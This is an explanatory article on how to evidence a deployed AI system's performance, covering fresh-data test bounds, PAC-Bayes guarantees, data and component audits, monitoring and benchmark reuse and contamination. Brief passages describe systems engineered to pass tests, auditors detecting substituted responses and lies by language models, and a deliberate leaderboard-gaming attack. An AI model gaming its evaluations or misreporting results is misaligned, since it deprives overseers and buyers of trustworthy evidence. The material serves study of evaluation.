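# How to show that a deployed AI system works: fresh-data testing, audits of training data and components, and monitoring in use

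## What has to be shown, and three kinds of evidence for it

An organisation that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs evidence of how well the system performs, whether it forecasts which patients will fall ill, answers customers' questions, carries out office tasks or drives a car. This evidence comes from testing the system on new cases, inspecting the data and ready-made components used to build it, and measuring its performance while people use it. Engineers and regulators disagree about how much each kind of evidence is worth.

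Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. A company offers a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that it made by adapting another firm's image-recognition model. The company reports that the classifier was correct on 94 per cent of test cases, provides a page describing the X-rays used to develop it, and promises to monitor it after installation.

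The hospital could not hold the seller to this score without knowing whose X-rays it covers, which machines took them and who judged the answers correct. A *performance claim* states how well a system does a named task, for a named population, under named conditions and over a named period. For example, the hospital might ask the seller to claim that, over the next twelve months, the software will flag at least 90 of every 100 pneumonias that radiologists later confirm in adult emergency patients X-rayed on the hospital's machines, with false alarms on at most 10 of every 100 clear images. The demand for such precision predates current AI. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report on critical software edited by Jackson, Thomas and Millett, notes that "No system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions." It requires every claim to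 state the properties promised, the assumptions about the system's surroundings and the level of dependability, preferably as a number.

Vague claims lead to disputes that more data cannot settle. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the case of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that a given score indicated the same risk in every group. The two sides were using different measures, and nobody had specified beforehand which one the tool had to satisfy.

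The claim also concerns more than the model. The *deployed system* is the model in real use, together with the data feeds, software, settings and people around it. In the hospital, that includes the X-ray machine, the threshold at which the program raises a flag, and the radiologist who acts on the flag or dismisses it. The National Research Council's committee discusses an accident that illustrates the distinction. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind, aquaplaned for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on, and overran the runway. The software withheld reverse thrust until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, as its specification required, because its designers had assumed that an aircraft without compressed gear must still be in the air.

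Performance means how well the system does its task, including whether it avoids unwanted behaviour. An office agent that books a flight but deletes a colleague's files in the process has performed badly. Buyers may also inspect training data to find out whether the developer infringed copyright or exposed patients' records, but those questions are separate from performance, because a classifier trained on stolen X-rays might be very accurate.

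### The basic terms

The developer of the seller's model assembled a *training set* of X-rays, each paired with the right answer. It then ran a procedure that adjusted the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the model's outputs matched those answers as often as possible. The answer recorded as right for a case is its *outcome label*, which may come from a later event, such as a laboratory result, or from expert review. If a label is wrong, a correct output counts as a mistake. The *error rate* is the share of cases on which the output and label disagree.

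A single error rate can make a program look better than it is. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a program that answers "clear" every time has an error rate of 5 per cent, which is lower than the seller's 6 per cent, but it misses every case. Claims about medical tests therefore usually give both *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that the test flags, and *specificity*, the share of clear cases that it does not flag.

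The error rate on the training set is nearly worthless as evidence, because training is designed to lower it. A model that had only memorised its examples would score perfectly on them. Trying to lower the training error can even raise the error on other cases, which is called *overfitting*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to the US Department of Defense, describes the usual remedy. Developers hold back part of the training data, typically 10 to 20 per cent, as a *validation set* for choosing between candidate models, while a separate evaluator keeps a *test set* that plays no part in training or design. The evaluator wants to know the *out-of-sample error*, the error rate over the whole range of cases the model could be given, but a fixed sample can only provide an estimate. If the model errs on k of n test cases, the estimate is k/n, and statistical theory gives a margin of error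 around it.

A *held-out test* evaluates a system on examples that nobody used to build or choose it. *Fresh data* meet a stricter standard, because neither the system nor its developers could have had access to them before the system was final. X-rays that the hospital takes in the month after delivery are fresh, but a public image collection that has been online for years is not, even if the developer says it was left out of training. *Contamination* means that test questions, answers or close variants appear in the data a model learned from or in sources it can look up. It matters most for language models, because their developers train them on much of the web.

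All this assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle once deployed. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use. A classifier trained on adults in one city may later be used on children in another, with a new scanner, or during an epidemic.

The other firm's image-recognition model is a *pretrained component*, a model trained earlier, often by someone else, that a developer builds on. Its *provenance*, like that of a data set, is its documented origin and history. Engineers had trouble with reused parts long before machine learning. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically.

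### What each kind of evidence answers

The seller's test score measures how often the system was right on new cases, provided that the cases really were new. A *track record* is further evidence of this. It is the system's results in real use, for instance at other hospitals, counted against *exposure*, the amount of use over which the failures occurred. Forty missed pneumonias in 2,000 patients is a much worse record than forty in two million. Both kinds of result come from past cases, so the hospital must still argue that its own patients and equipment are enough like the earlier ones.

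The page about the X-rays is a different kind of evidence because it describes what the system was made from. An *input audit* goes further. Someone inspects the training data directly, checking their origin, contents, labels and gaps. A *component audit* does the same for a pretrained component, checking its origin, version, weights and known faults. If the auditor finds no children in the training set, the hospital has good reason to worry about its paediatric ward, but it can't tell from the audit how often the software will err there. The software might still generalise well to children.

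*Monitoring* measures how often the hospital's system is currently correct. The term covers any measurement, continuous or periodic, made after a system has entered real use, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it about as broadly. Monitoring covers the same patients, machines and staff that the claim is about. But the results arrive only after the software has handled those patients, and they depend on outcome labels, which may come weeks late or never. If radiologists re-read only the X-rays that the software flags, the count will not include the pneumonias it missed.

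### Who trusts which evidence

Machine learning research has developed by measuring outputs. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the method as splitting the data, allowing "anything" on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the result as an "iron rule", under which a new technique is justified largely by beating the best previous score. For generative AI, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) looks to organised contests for the same rigour because of how they deal with leaked and contaminated test data. Judging a system by its outputs is attractive because it makes the seller's methods irrelevant. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because it relieved patients' pain.

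The best case for benchmarks is Hardt's finding that model rankings carry over remarkably well from one data set to another. Researchers built a collection of noisy web images as unlike the standard ImageNet collection as they could make it. When they retrained the well-known models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. But accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar data sets. So the hospital may be able to use a benchmark to choose between two classifiers and still not know how many pneumonias either will miss.

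The case for looking inside a system starts from the seller's incentives and how little outsiders can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. It calls for independent auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. It also warns of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole system. The paper is about the safety and security of the most advanced AI companies, so its argument applies to a hospital classifier only by analogy. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for safety-critical uses, makes the more general and more categorical claim that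 assurance "can only be provided by understanding" the process that produces and uses the component.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access to a model helps an auditor. They used a small neural network as the auditor and varied how far into the audited model it could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. In one task, it estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. Access was decisive in a second task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, access to the first hidden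 layer was crucial, and more data and computing power helped modestly.

These results suggest that the dispute has no single answer. An outsider can estimate an average by testing many cases, but investigating suspected tampering calls for access to the system's internals. However, Goyal and colleagues gave their auditor the models' internal signals and did not test what it could have learned from the training data. Better auditing methods might also reveal more with the same resources.

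Vadlamani and colleagues come closest to trusting only evidence from use. They argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, when users adapt to the outputs, data drift, and people use the system in ways nobody planned. Companies can also engineer a product to pass its test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. They therefore treat auditing as the statistical problem of continuously judging, under uncertainty, whether a running system violates the limits set for it. But they accept that testing before release catches some classes of failure, and they also want audits of the development process. Brundage and colleagues, who favour inspection, also ask for continuous monitoring, because a sound audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The disagreement is over which evidence should decide the matter when the buyer cannot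 get all of it.

### Product and process in software safety

Software engineers had much the same argument decades earlier. John Rushby, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), divides the evidence for a safety claim into evidence about the product, such as tests and formal proofs, and evidence about the process used to build it. Certifiers of critical software relied heavily on evidence about process. For the most critical software, for example, the avionics standard DO-178 prescribes a burdensome scheme for deciding how thoroughly tests must exercise the code's logical conditions.

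Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, thought this was backwards, and used baby walkers as an example. To find out whether a walker tips over, a regulator applies published tests and measures the force needed to tip it, rather than studying the manufacturer's design reviews. They complained that for a pacemaker, regulators relied instead on generic standards for the software process. They also recognized that product tests can miss hazards. The original stability tests could not show whether a baby would fall down the stairs, and Canada eventually banned walkers. Their regulator also examines the walker's materials for anything that could harm the baby, which is sensible because examining the paint can directly reveal poison, though not a tendency to tip.

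The National Research Council's committee largely favoured evidence from the product over evidence from the process. A factory's items are alike, so a sample of them is evidence about the process, and the process is evidence about the items nobody sampled. Software makers rarely build the same thing twice, and an organisation with the best process can still produce seriously flawed software. Rigorous process, the committee concluded, "is not per se evidence of dependability." It did concede that the excellent record of avionics software probably owed much to the industry's safety culture, which standards like DO-178 may have encouraged. Process is also needed to establish that the software in the field is the same software that the testers examined, which no test can do. If the seller swaps in a newer pretrained model after the test without saying so, the 94 per cent result is for a different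 product.

The committee did not think testing was enough either, though it called testing indispensable. It held that even large test suites exercise too few paths through a program to support claims of very high dependability, and that claims of less than one failure in a billion hours based on tests and good process had "no scientific basis". Long service was also insufficient, because a complex program has so many internal states that several years of use by millions of people may not cover them. The committee instead proposed a *dependability case*, an explicit argument from evidence to claim that combines testing with analysis of the software itself.

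That remedy transfers only in part. Analysis traces a property through the code, but no line of code in an X-ray classifier specifies what pneumonia looks like. Inspecting the classifier's training data is closer to process evidence, because it concerns how the classifier was made. The pretrained component is hard to classify, because its history is process but its weights are part of the product. But the hospital's requirement is much less strict than one failure in a billion hours. It wants the classifier to catch 90 of every 100 pneumonias, which it can check by counting.

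The older argument lacked a measured link between how well people build a system and how well it works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) collect evidence of both by interviewing the people responsible for a system and examining its data, models and results. They argue that the two sorts of evidence give "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality. They tried the method on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They do not try to show that better process causes better outcomes, which would take long-running studies across many fields. For now, they rely on the widely accepted premise that it does.

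## What a test on fresh data proves

The hospital can run the seller's classifier on new X-rays, count the mistakes, and use elementary probability to turn that count into a limit on the classifier's error rate. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) explains the reasoning for classifiers that choose between two answers.

### From a count of errors to a limit

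The hospital draws m cases independently and at random from the population it cares about. Nobody knows the classifier's out-of-sample error, or *true error rate*, p, but each test case works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability p. The number of errors therefore follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of k errors or fewer is

Pr(at most k errors) = Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

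where C(m, j) is the number of ways of choosing j cases out of m.

This probability falls as p rises, since a bad classifier seldom makes few mistakes. The hospital picks a small number δ (delta), the risk of a false conclusion that it is willing to run. It then finds every value of p for which a result as good as the observed one has a probability of at least δ, and takes the largest as its upper limit:

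upper limit = max { p : Pr(at most k errors) ≥ δ }.

Langford's *test set bound* states that, for every population and every classifier, the true error rate is at or below this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit falls below the true error rate p only if the test produces so few errors that a classifier with error rate p would make that few or fewer with probability less than δ. The combined probability of all such results is also less than δ.

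The arithmetic is easiest when the classifier makes no errors. The probability of m correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is never more than e^(−pm). Setting the latter equal to δ and solving for p gives

true error rate ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

If the hospital tests 300 cases, finds no errors and chooses δ = 0.05, the limit is ln(20)/300, or 0.9986 per cent. The test therefore supports the claim "under 1 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the hospital would then need 473 cases in total, with no second error, to support the same claim.

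The 95 per cent means that a hospital using this method for many purchases would set the limit too low in at most one purchase in twenty. The chance that this particular classifier is good may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the hospital believed before the test.

The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit. Langford's example is a weather forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. Allowing a 5 per cent risk at each end gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.30 to 0.47 for the true error rate, which is still wide after 100 cases.

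A rougher formula shows how the doubt shrinks with more cases:

true error rate ≤ k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, whatever the observed error rate. The exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter limit when errors are rare. If the system makes no errors in 10,000 cases, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.03 per cent. Langford therefore recommends computing the binomial tail exactly, which any computer can now do.

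Many researchers use a different shortcut, treating the score as if it followed a bell curve and reporting the average plus or minus two standard errors. The approximation is good for large samples and middling error rates, but it fails for good classifiers. If the test finds no errors, the estimated spread is zero, which implies perfect certainty however few cases were tested. Langford found intervals that extended below zero or above one when he used the shortcut on decision trees with standard data sets. Two decades later, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticised the same shortcut in tests of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. The paper recommends Wilson score intervals, an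 older method designed for proportions, or Bayesian intervals.

The hospital should ask for the number of cases along with the score. The seller's 94 per cent could mean 3 errors in 50 X-rays, which is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 15 per cent. If it means 300 errors in 5,000, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 6.6 per cent.

### The learner and the verifier

Langford describes the bound as a game in which a "Learner" tries to convince a reasonable "Verifier" that it has learned something. The learner hands over a finished classifier. The verifier then draws test cases, counts the errors and computes the bound. The learner's only obligation is to commit to the classifier without knowledge of the test cases.

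The verifier needs to know nothing else about the classifier, because the theorem holds for any classifier, including a neural network with a trillion weights, a page of hand-written rules or a panel of doctors. It holds even if the seller trained the system on stolen, mislabelled or unsuitable X-rays and lied about how it was built, provided the seller could not see or influence the test. This is the strongest argument for judging a system by its outputs. A buyer who can draw and label fresh cases can establish an error rate and needs nothing from the seller except access to the system.

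The game also shows why an independent party should hold the test data. If the seller builds the classifier and keeps the test set, the buyer has only the seller's word that the seller committed to the classifier before seeing the test data. Sellers who reuse or leak test cases break this rule less obviously.

### Guarantees computed from training data

Cases kept for testing cannot be used to train the model. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, put the usual share at 10 to 35 per cent of the data. Langford notes that for some problems a few more training examples would take a learner from guessing to perfect accuracy. Theorists have therefore long tried to derive a guarantee from the training data alone. Their results come closest to a mathematical argument for trusting evidence about how a developer built a model.

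The obstacle is overfitting, because among a million candidate models some will fit the training examples by luck. The *Occam's razor bound* deals with this by spreading the permitted risk over all the candidates. Before seeing any data, the developer gives each possible classifier c a weight P(c), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The test set bound then applies to each classifier with risk δP(c) in place of δ. The risks add up to at most δ, so all the limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the developer is free to pick any classifier after seeing the data. In the rougher form,

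true error rate ≤ k/m + √( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where k now counts errors on the training examples.

The name comes from a natural way of choosing the weights, in which a classifier that takes b bits to describe in some fixed language gets the weight 2 to the power −b. The extra term ln(1/P(c)) then equals b × ln 2, so the penalty is small for simple classifiers and large for complicated ones. If the 100 days in the rain example had been training data, and the forecaster had given the "no rain" rule a weight of 0.1 beforehand, the interval would be only slightly wider, from 0.26 to 0.51.

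The margin is far wider for models of realistic size. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a model that takes 10,000 bits to describe has a margin of about 59 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for a test on 10,000 fresh examples. Even so, 10,000 bits is only about 1,250 characters of plain text. To reduce the margin to ten points, a developer needs roughly 35 training examples for every bit in the model's description.

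Langford's second game also requires more of the verifier, who must record the weights before the developer sees the data and must know that the training examples were drawn independently from the right population. A hospital could not take a seller's word for the second condition if the seller had scraped X-rays from the web. So a guarantee based on training data means nothing without an input audit.

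*PAC-Bayes bounds* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise the idea. The developer chooses a probability distribution Q over classifiers instead of a single classifier, and the penalty depends on how far Q is from a distribution P fixed in advance. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q concentrates on classifiers to which P gave little weight. If Q puts all its weight on a single classifier c, the divergence is ln(1/P(c)) and the result is almost the Occam bound. The method can also handle models whose weights vary continuously, such as neural networks.

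For many years these bounds were usually *vacuous* for large networks, meaning that they guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion weights. It counts every token (a word or piece of a word) as an example, for a total of 1.2 trillion, and uses a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. Under its bound for the 7-billion-weight model, the model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing.

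This result holds only for a version of the model that stores its weights in about two bits each, and it covers only new continuations of passages already in the data, not new passages. The size penalty also distorts comparisons between models. The 70-billion-weight model got a worse guarantee, 58.3 per cent, although larger models in the family generally predicted the text better.

A guarantee is called "non-vacuous" if it is better than guessing, which can be a low standard. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound on a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured in bits. For the older model GPT-2, the bound was 14.84 bits, compared with a measured error of 7.37 and 15.62 for random guessing. With a smaller sample, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, worse than guessing.

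Some recent work has obtained tighter guarantees by reducing how much of the model the developer has to describe. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from a public model with 4 billion weights and counted only the changes made by further training. They trained a "teacher" in the ordinary way on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The student's guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of its measured accuracy, and above the original model's accuracy in all four subject areas. But the student kept only 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, and the guarantee does not cover the teacher. A test on 4,096 fresh problems would have given a margin of about 2 points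 for either the student or the teacher.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compared the two approaches by adapting five safety classifiers, models that judge whether another model's answers are acceptable, to four data sets. The standard adaptation method, LoRA, gave only vacuous guarantees, even with 300,000 examples. A compact variant, whose changes to the model can be described in as few as 80 bits, gave useful guarantees in every case. On the smallest data set, with 792 examples, the compact classifiers had error rates of 14 to 20 per cent and guaranteed upper limits of 36 to 40 per cent. The standard LoRA classifiers had no useful guarantee but error rates of only 9 to 11 per cent, so a developer who insisted on a guarantee from training data would have deployed the less accurate system.

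They also set aside some of the training data and used it to compute a test bound. When they set aside very little, the training-data guarantee was tighter than the test bound by up to 27 percentage points. The test bound became tighter once they held out about 10 per cent of the examples on the two small data sets and 1 per cent on a larger one. On the largest data set, the two stayed within 3 points of each other. So training-data guarantees are most useful when labelled cases are scarce, which is common in safety work.

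Even these guarantees hold only if the original, pretrained safety classifier was fixed before anyone drew the examples. If its makers had already trained it on those examples, the calculation would be invalid, and the only way to find out whether they did is to trace the data they used.

One recent method avoids shrinking the model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Than and Phan (2025) divided the space of possible images into 200 regions and computed guarantees for 30 unmodified image classifiers from how the training images fell across the regions. ResNet50, a widely used network, had a measured error rate of 23.9 per cent. Its guaranteed upper limit was between 39.6 and 49.8 per cent, depending on how they drew the regions, and the lowest figure required a separate set of images to place them. A test on 50,000 fresh images with the same measured error would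 have given an upper limit of about 24.4 per cent.

Their figures also show why such a guarantee is a poor guide for a buyer. For a given set of regions, the method adds the same amount to every network's training error, so it ranks the networks by how well they fit the training images. With randomly placed regions, the guaranteed maximum error was 40.1 per cent for one vision transformer and 42.2 per cent for a large RegNet network. But on the test images, the transformer was wrong 20.3 per cent of the time and the RegNet 11.8 per cent.

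Some theorists doubt that the tightest PAC-Bayes results for deep networks reveal much about training. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that researchers usually get these results by using one part of the data to choose P and the rest to choose Q. If Q hardly differs from P, the second part has in effect served as a test set, and the method is "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". Even when data are scarce, the training-data approach is not always better. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tuned both kinds of bound as hard as they could on simple artificial tasks with 30 to 60 examples, and the exact binomial test bound still gave the better guarantees.

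Defenders of the training-data approach reply that it answers a different question. Lamb and colleagues observe that a simple model and a complicated one with equal scores get the same test bound, so the bound cannot explain why some models generalise. That is a fair scientific point, but a hospital that wants to know how often its classifier will be wrong does not need the explanation.

### London's case for accuracy over explanation

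The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain. This was his reply to critics who said doctors would be abandoning their responsibilities if they relied on systems whose reasoning nobody could explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without knowing for certain why it works, and aspirin has a similar history. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a treatment helps. London concludes that when causes are this poorly understood, explaining how a result comes about can matter less than producing it reliably and checking it.

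The test set bound supports the last step. If the hospital can test the classifier on its own patients, an explanation of how it works adds no information about its accuracy beyond the measured error rate. Preferring explainable systems could leave patients with a less accurate one.

The analogy with drugs is imperfect, because a drug trial compares how many patients recover with and without the drug, while a test of the classifier only compares its outputs with labels. The software could agree with radiologists on 94 per cent of X-rays without helping any patients, for instance if it catches only the pneumonias that doctors would have caught anyway. To match the evidence for aspirin, the hospital would need a trial of patient care with and without the software.

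A drug's test results also apply more widely than a classifier's. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, and human bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways. A classifier may rely on something peculiar to the hospital where the seller tested it, such as the marks that one brand of scanner leaves on an image. Knowing what the classifier relies on would help the buyer judge whether the seller's result applies elsewhere. London could reply that the buyer should simply test it again, and that is the better course when the buyer can get 300 labelled cases. London's argument is much weaker for a buyer who has to rely on somebody else's test. It also concerns only explanations of a system's decisions, so it doesn't show that inspecting the training data is pointless.

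### What the guarantee assumes

The test set bound relies on several assumptions about the test, though none about the classifier. One is that the examples are drawn independently, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in the model. Even in the rain example, the days are not fully independent, because wet days come in runs. In a hospital, 300 X-rays might come from 30 patients with ten images each. If the classifier tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent cases would, and a perfect score supports an error rate of under 10 per cent instead of under 1 per cent.

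Language models can give different answers to the same question, which adds a second source of chance to a test result. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the chance involved in choosing the questions. Asking each question many times reduces only the randomness in the answers. A developer who asks a model each of 100 questions 64 times gets 6,400 answers, but still has only 100 questions to generalise from.

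The test cases must also come from the population that the performance claim covers, because the limit may not hold after a distribution shift. Zhu and colleagues say this of their own bounds, and for a new population they propose collecting labelled examples from it. With those examples, the formula no longer needs a penalty for the model's complexity and becomes an ordinary test bound.

The guarantee holds only while the system stays as it was during the test. Lamb and colleagues use classifiers to judge another model's answers, so both the classifier and the other model must stay the same. Their guarantee lapses if anyone changes the other model's weights, the way it selects words, its standing instructions or the mix of requests it receives. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a new threshold for raising a flag, or an update that the seller installs overnight.

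The labels must be right as well, because the bound applies to how often the classifier disagrees with them. If radiologists mislabel 3 per cent of the X-rays and the classifier disagrees with 6 per cent of the labels, its real error rate could be from 3 to 9 per cent. Testing more cases will not narrow that range. The hospital would have to pay for better labels, perhaps from a second reader or a laboratory test.

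Finally, the guarantee is an average over everyone in the test. The hospital claimed that the software would flag at least 90 of every 100 pneumonias, so only patients with pneumonia count towards that figure. If 5 per cent of X-rays show the disease, a test of 1,000 contains about 50 relevant cases, and the software can miss only one of them for the result to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Software with a true miss rate of 6 per cent meets the claim but would usually fail this test. With 200 pneumonias it could miss 12 and pass, but finding 200 would take about 4,000 X-rays.

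A test supports weaker claims about small groups of patients than about all patients together. If 15 of the 300 patients in an error-free test were children, the result supports only the claim that the error rate for children is at most 18 per cent. If 5 per cent of the hospital's patients are children, even a test of 1,000 X-rays will include only two or three children with pneumonia. Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false conclusion. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is under 1 per cent in all ten of its patient groups, the hospital could accept only a 0.5 per cent risk of a false conclusion for each group. It would then need 528 cases without an error in each group, or 5,280 in all.

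## When the test data are not fresh

The test set bound holds only if the developer chose the system without knowledge of the test cases. Developers can break this condition unintentionally, by using the same test to choose among many versions of a system or by training a model on so much of the web that the training data include the test questions.

### Choosing by the test

Suppose the seller has 20 versions of its pneumonia classifier, all with a true error rate of 10 per cent, and tests each on the same 300 X-rays. Each version will make 30 errors on average, but if they err independently, the best of the 20 will typically make about 21 by chance. The seller delivers that one and reports an accuracy of 93 per cent, three points too high. The test set bound then gives an upper limit just below 10 per cent, which is lower than the true error rate. The risk of such a mistake is at most 5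 per cent for a version picked in advance, but it can reach 64 per cent for the version with the fewest errors out of 20.

If the seller fixed all 20 versions before the test and discloses them, the hospital can correct for the choice among them by allowing each version a twentieth of the permitted risk. The limit for 21 errors then rises to about 12 per cent. But developers usually look at a result, change something and test again, so each version depends on earlier scores and nobody can list the versions in advance.

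Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a reused holdout set can be with an experiment on random data. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into one classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50 per cent because the labels were random. Each chosen variable happened to match the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and combining 500 of them added these small advantages together.

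Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, is a program called Thresholdout that controls access to the holdout set. The analyst can use the training data freely, but must send the program each question about the holdout set, such as how accurate a certain classifier is. The program computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering questions. The noise, which the program also adds to the threshold, hides the influence of any single case.

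The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them expose overfitting. When the data were pure noise, it prevented the false discovery, and when Dwork and colleagues added 20 informative variables, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues also used looser settings in the experiment than their proof requires.

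### How much harm reuse has done

Researchers have commonly reused public tests without any such protection, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). The developers of the language model RoBERTa, for example, kept whichever saved version scored best on a set of questions and reported its score on the same questions.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined whether almost ten years of intensive use had made two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, less reliable as tests. They built a new test set for each from the original source, following the original labelling instructions, and ran a decade's worth of models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83 to 72 per cent.

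They divided the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

old error − new error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap.

The adaptivity gap comes from tuning models to the old test, the distribution gap from differences between the old and new images, and the generalisation gap from chance in drawing the new ones. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for only about one point. Tuning probably did not cause the rest. It should have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from, but they lost less than older models. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test was worth 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. A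 buyer who expected 83 per cent accuracy would still have got less on the new images.

Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during a contest and uses another part for the final ranking. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of over a hundred Kaggle contests that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the part used for the running scores. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, so most scores have little influence on what they build next.

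That explanation is less reassuring for language models, which developers judge on many criteria at once. A model with a mediocre average may still be the best at coding. This means many more results can influence later work. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved how much this matters in the worst case. Suppose developers submit k models, each designed using feedback on earlier ones. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to keep the best scores accurate grows in proportion to log k. Once the number of criteria is a modest multiple of log k, the required size grows in proportion to √k. For a million submissions, the natural log of k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

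Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Their program made thousands of submissions, each of which randomly assigned every question to one of two models, and then combined the submissions according to the feedback. When the leaderboard published the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched on all tasks, in 95 per cent of trials the attack produced a winner that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard published only new overall records, this happened in 49 per cent of trials. The manipulation was deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

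### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination can do more damage than reuse, because a model that has seen the answers learns more from them than a developer could infer from scores. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. It gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it was before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests from the original fix determine whether it passes. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers had checked, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

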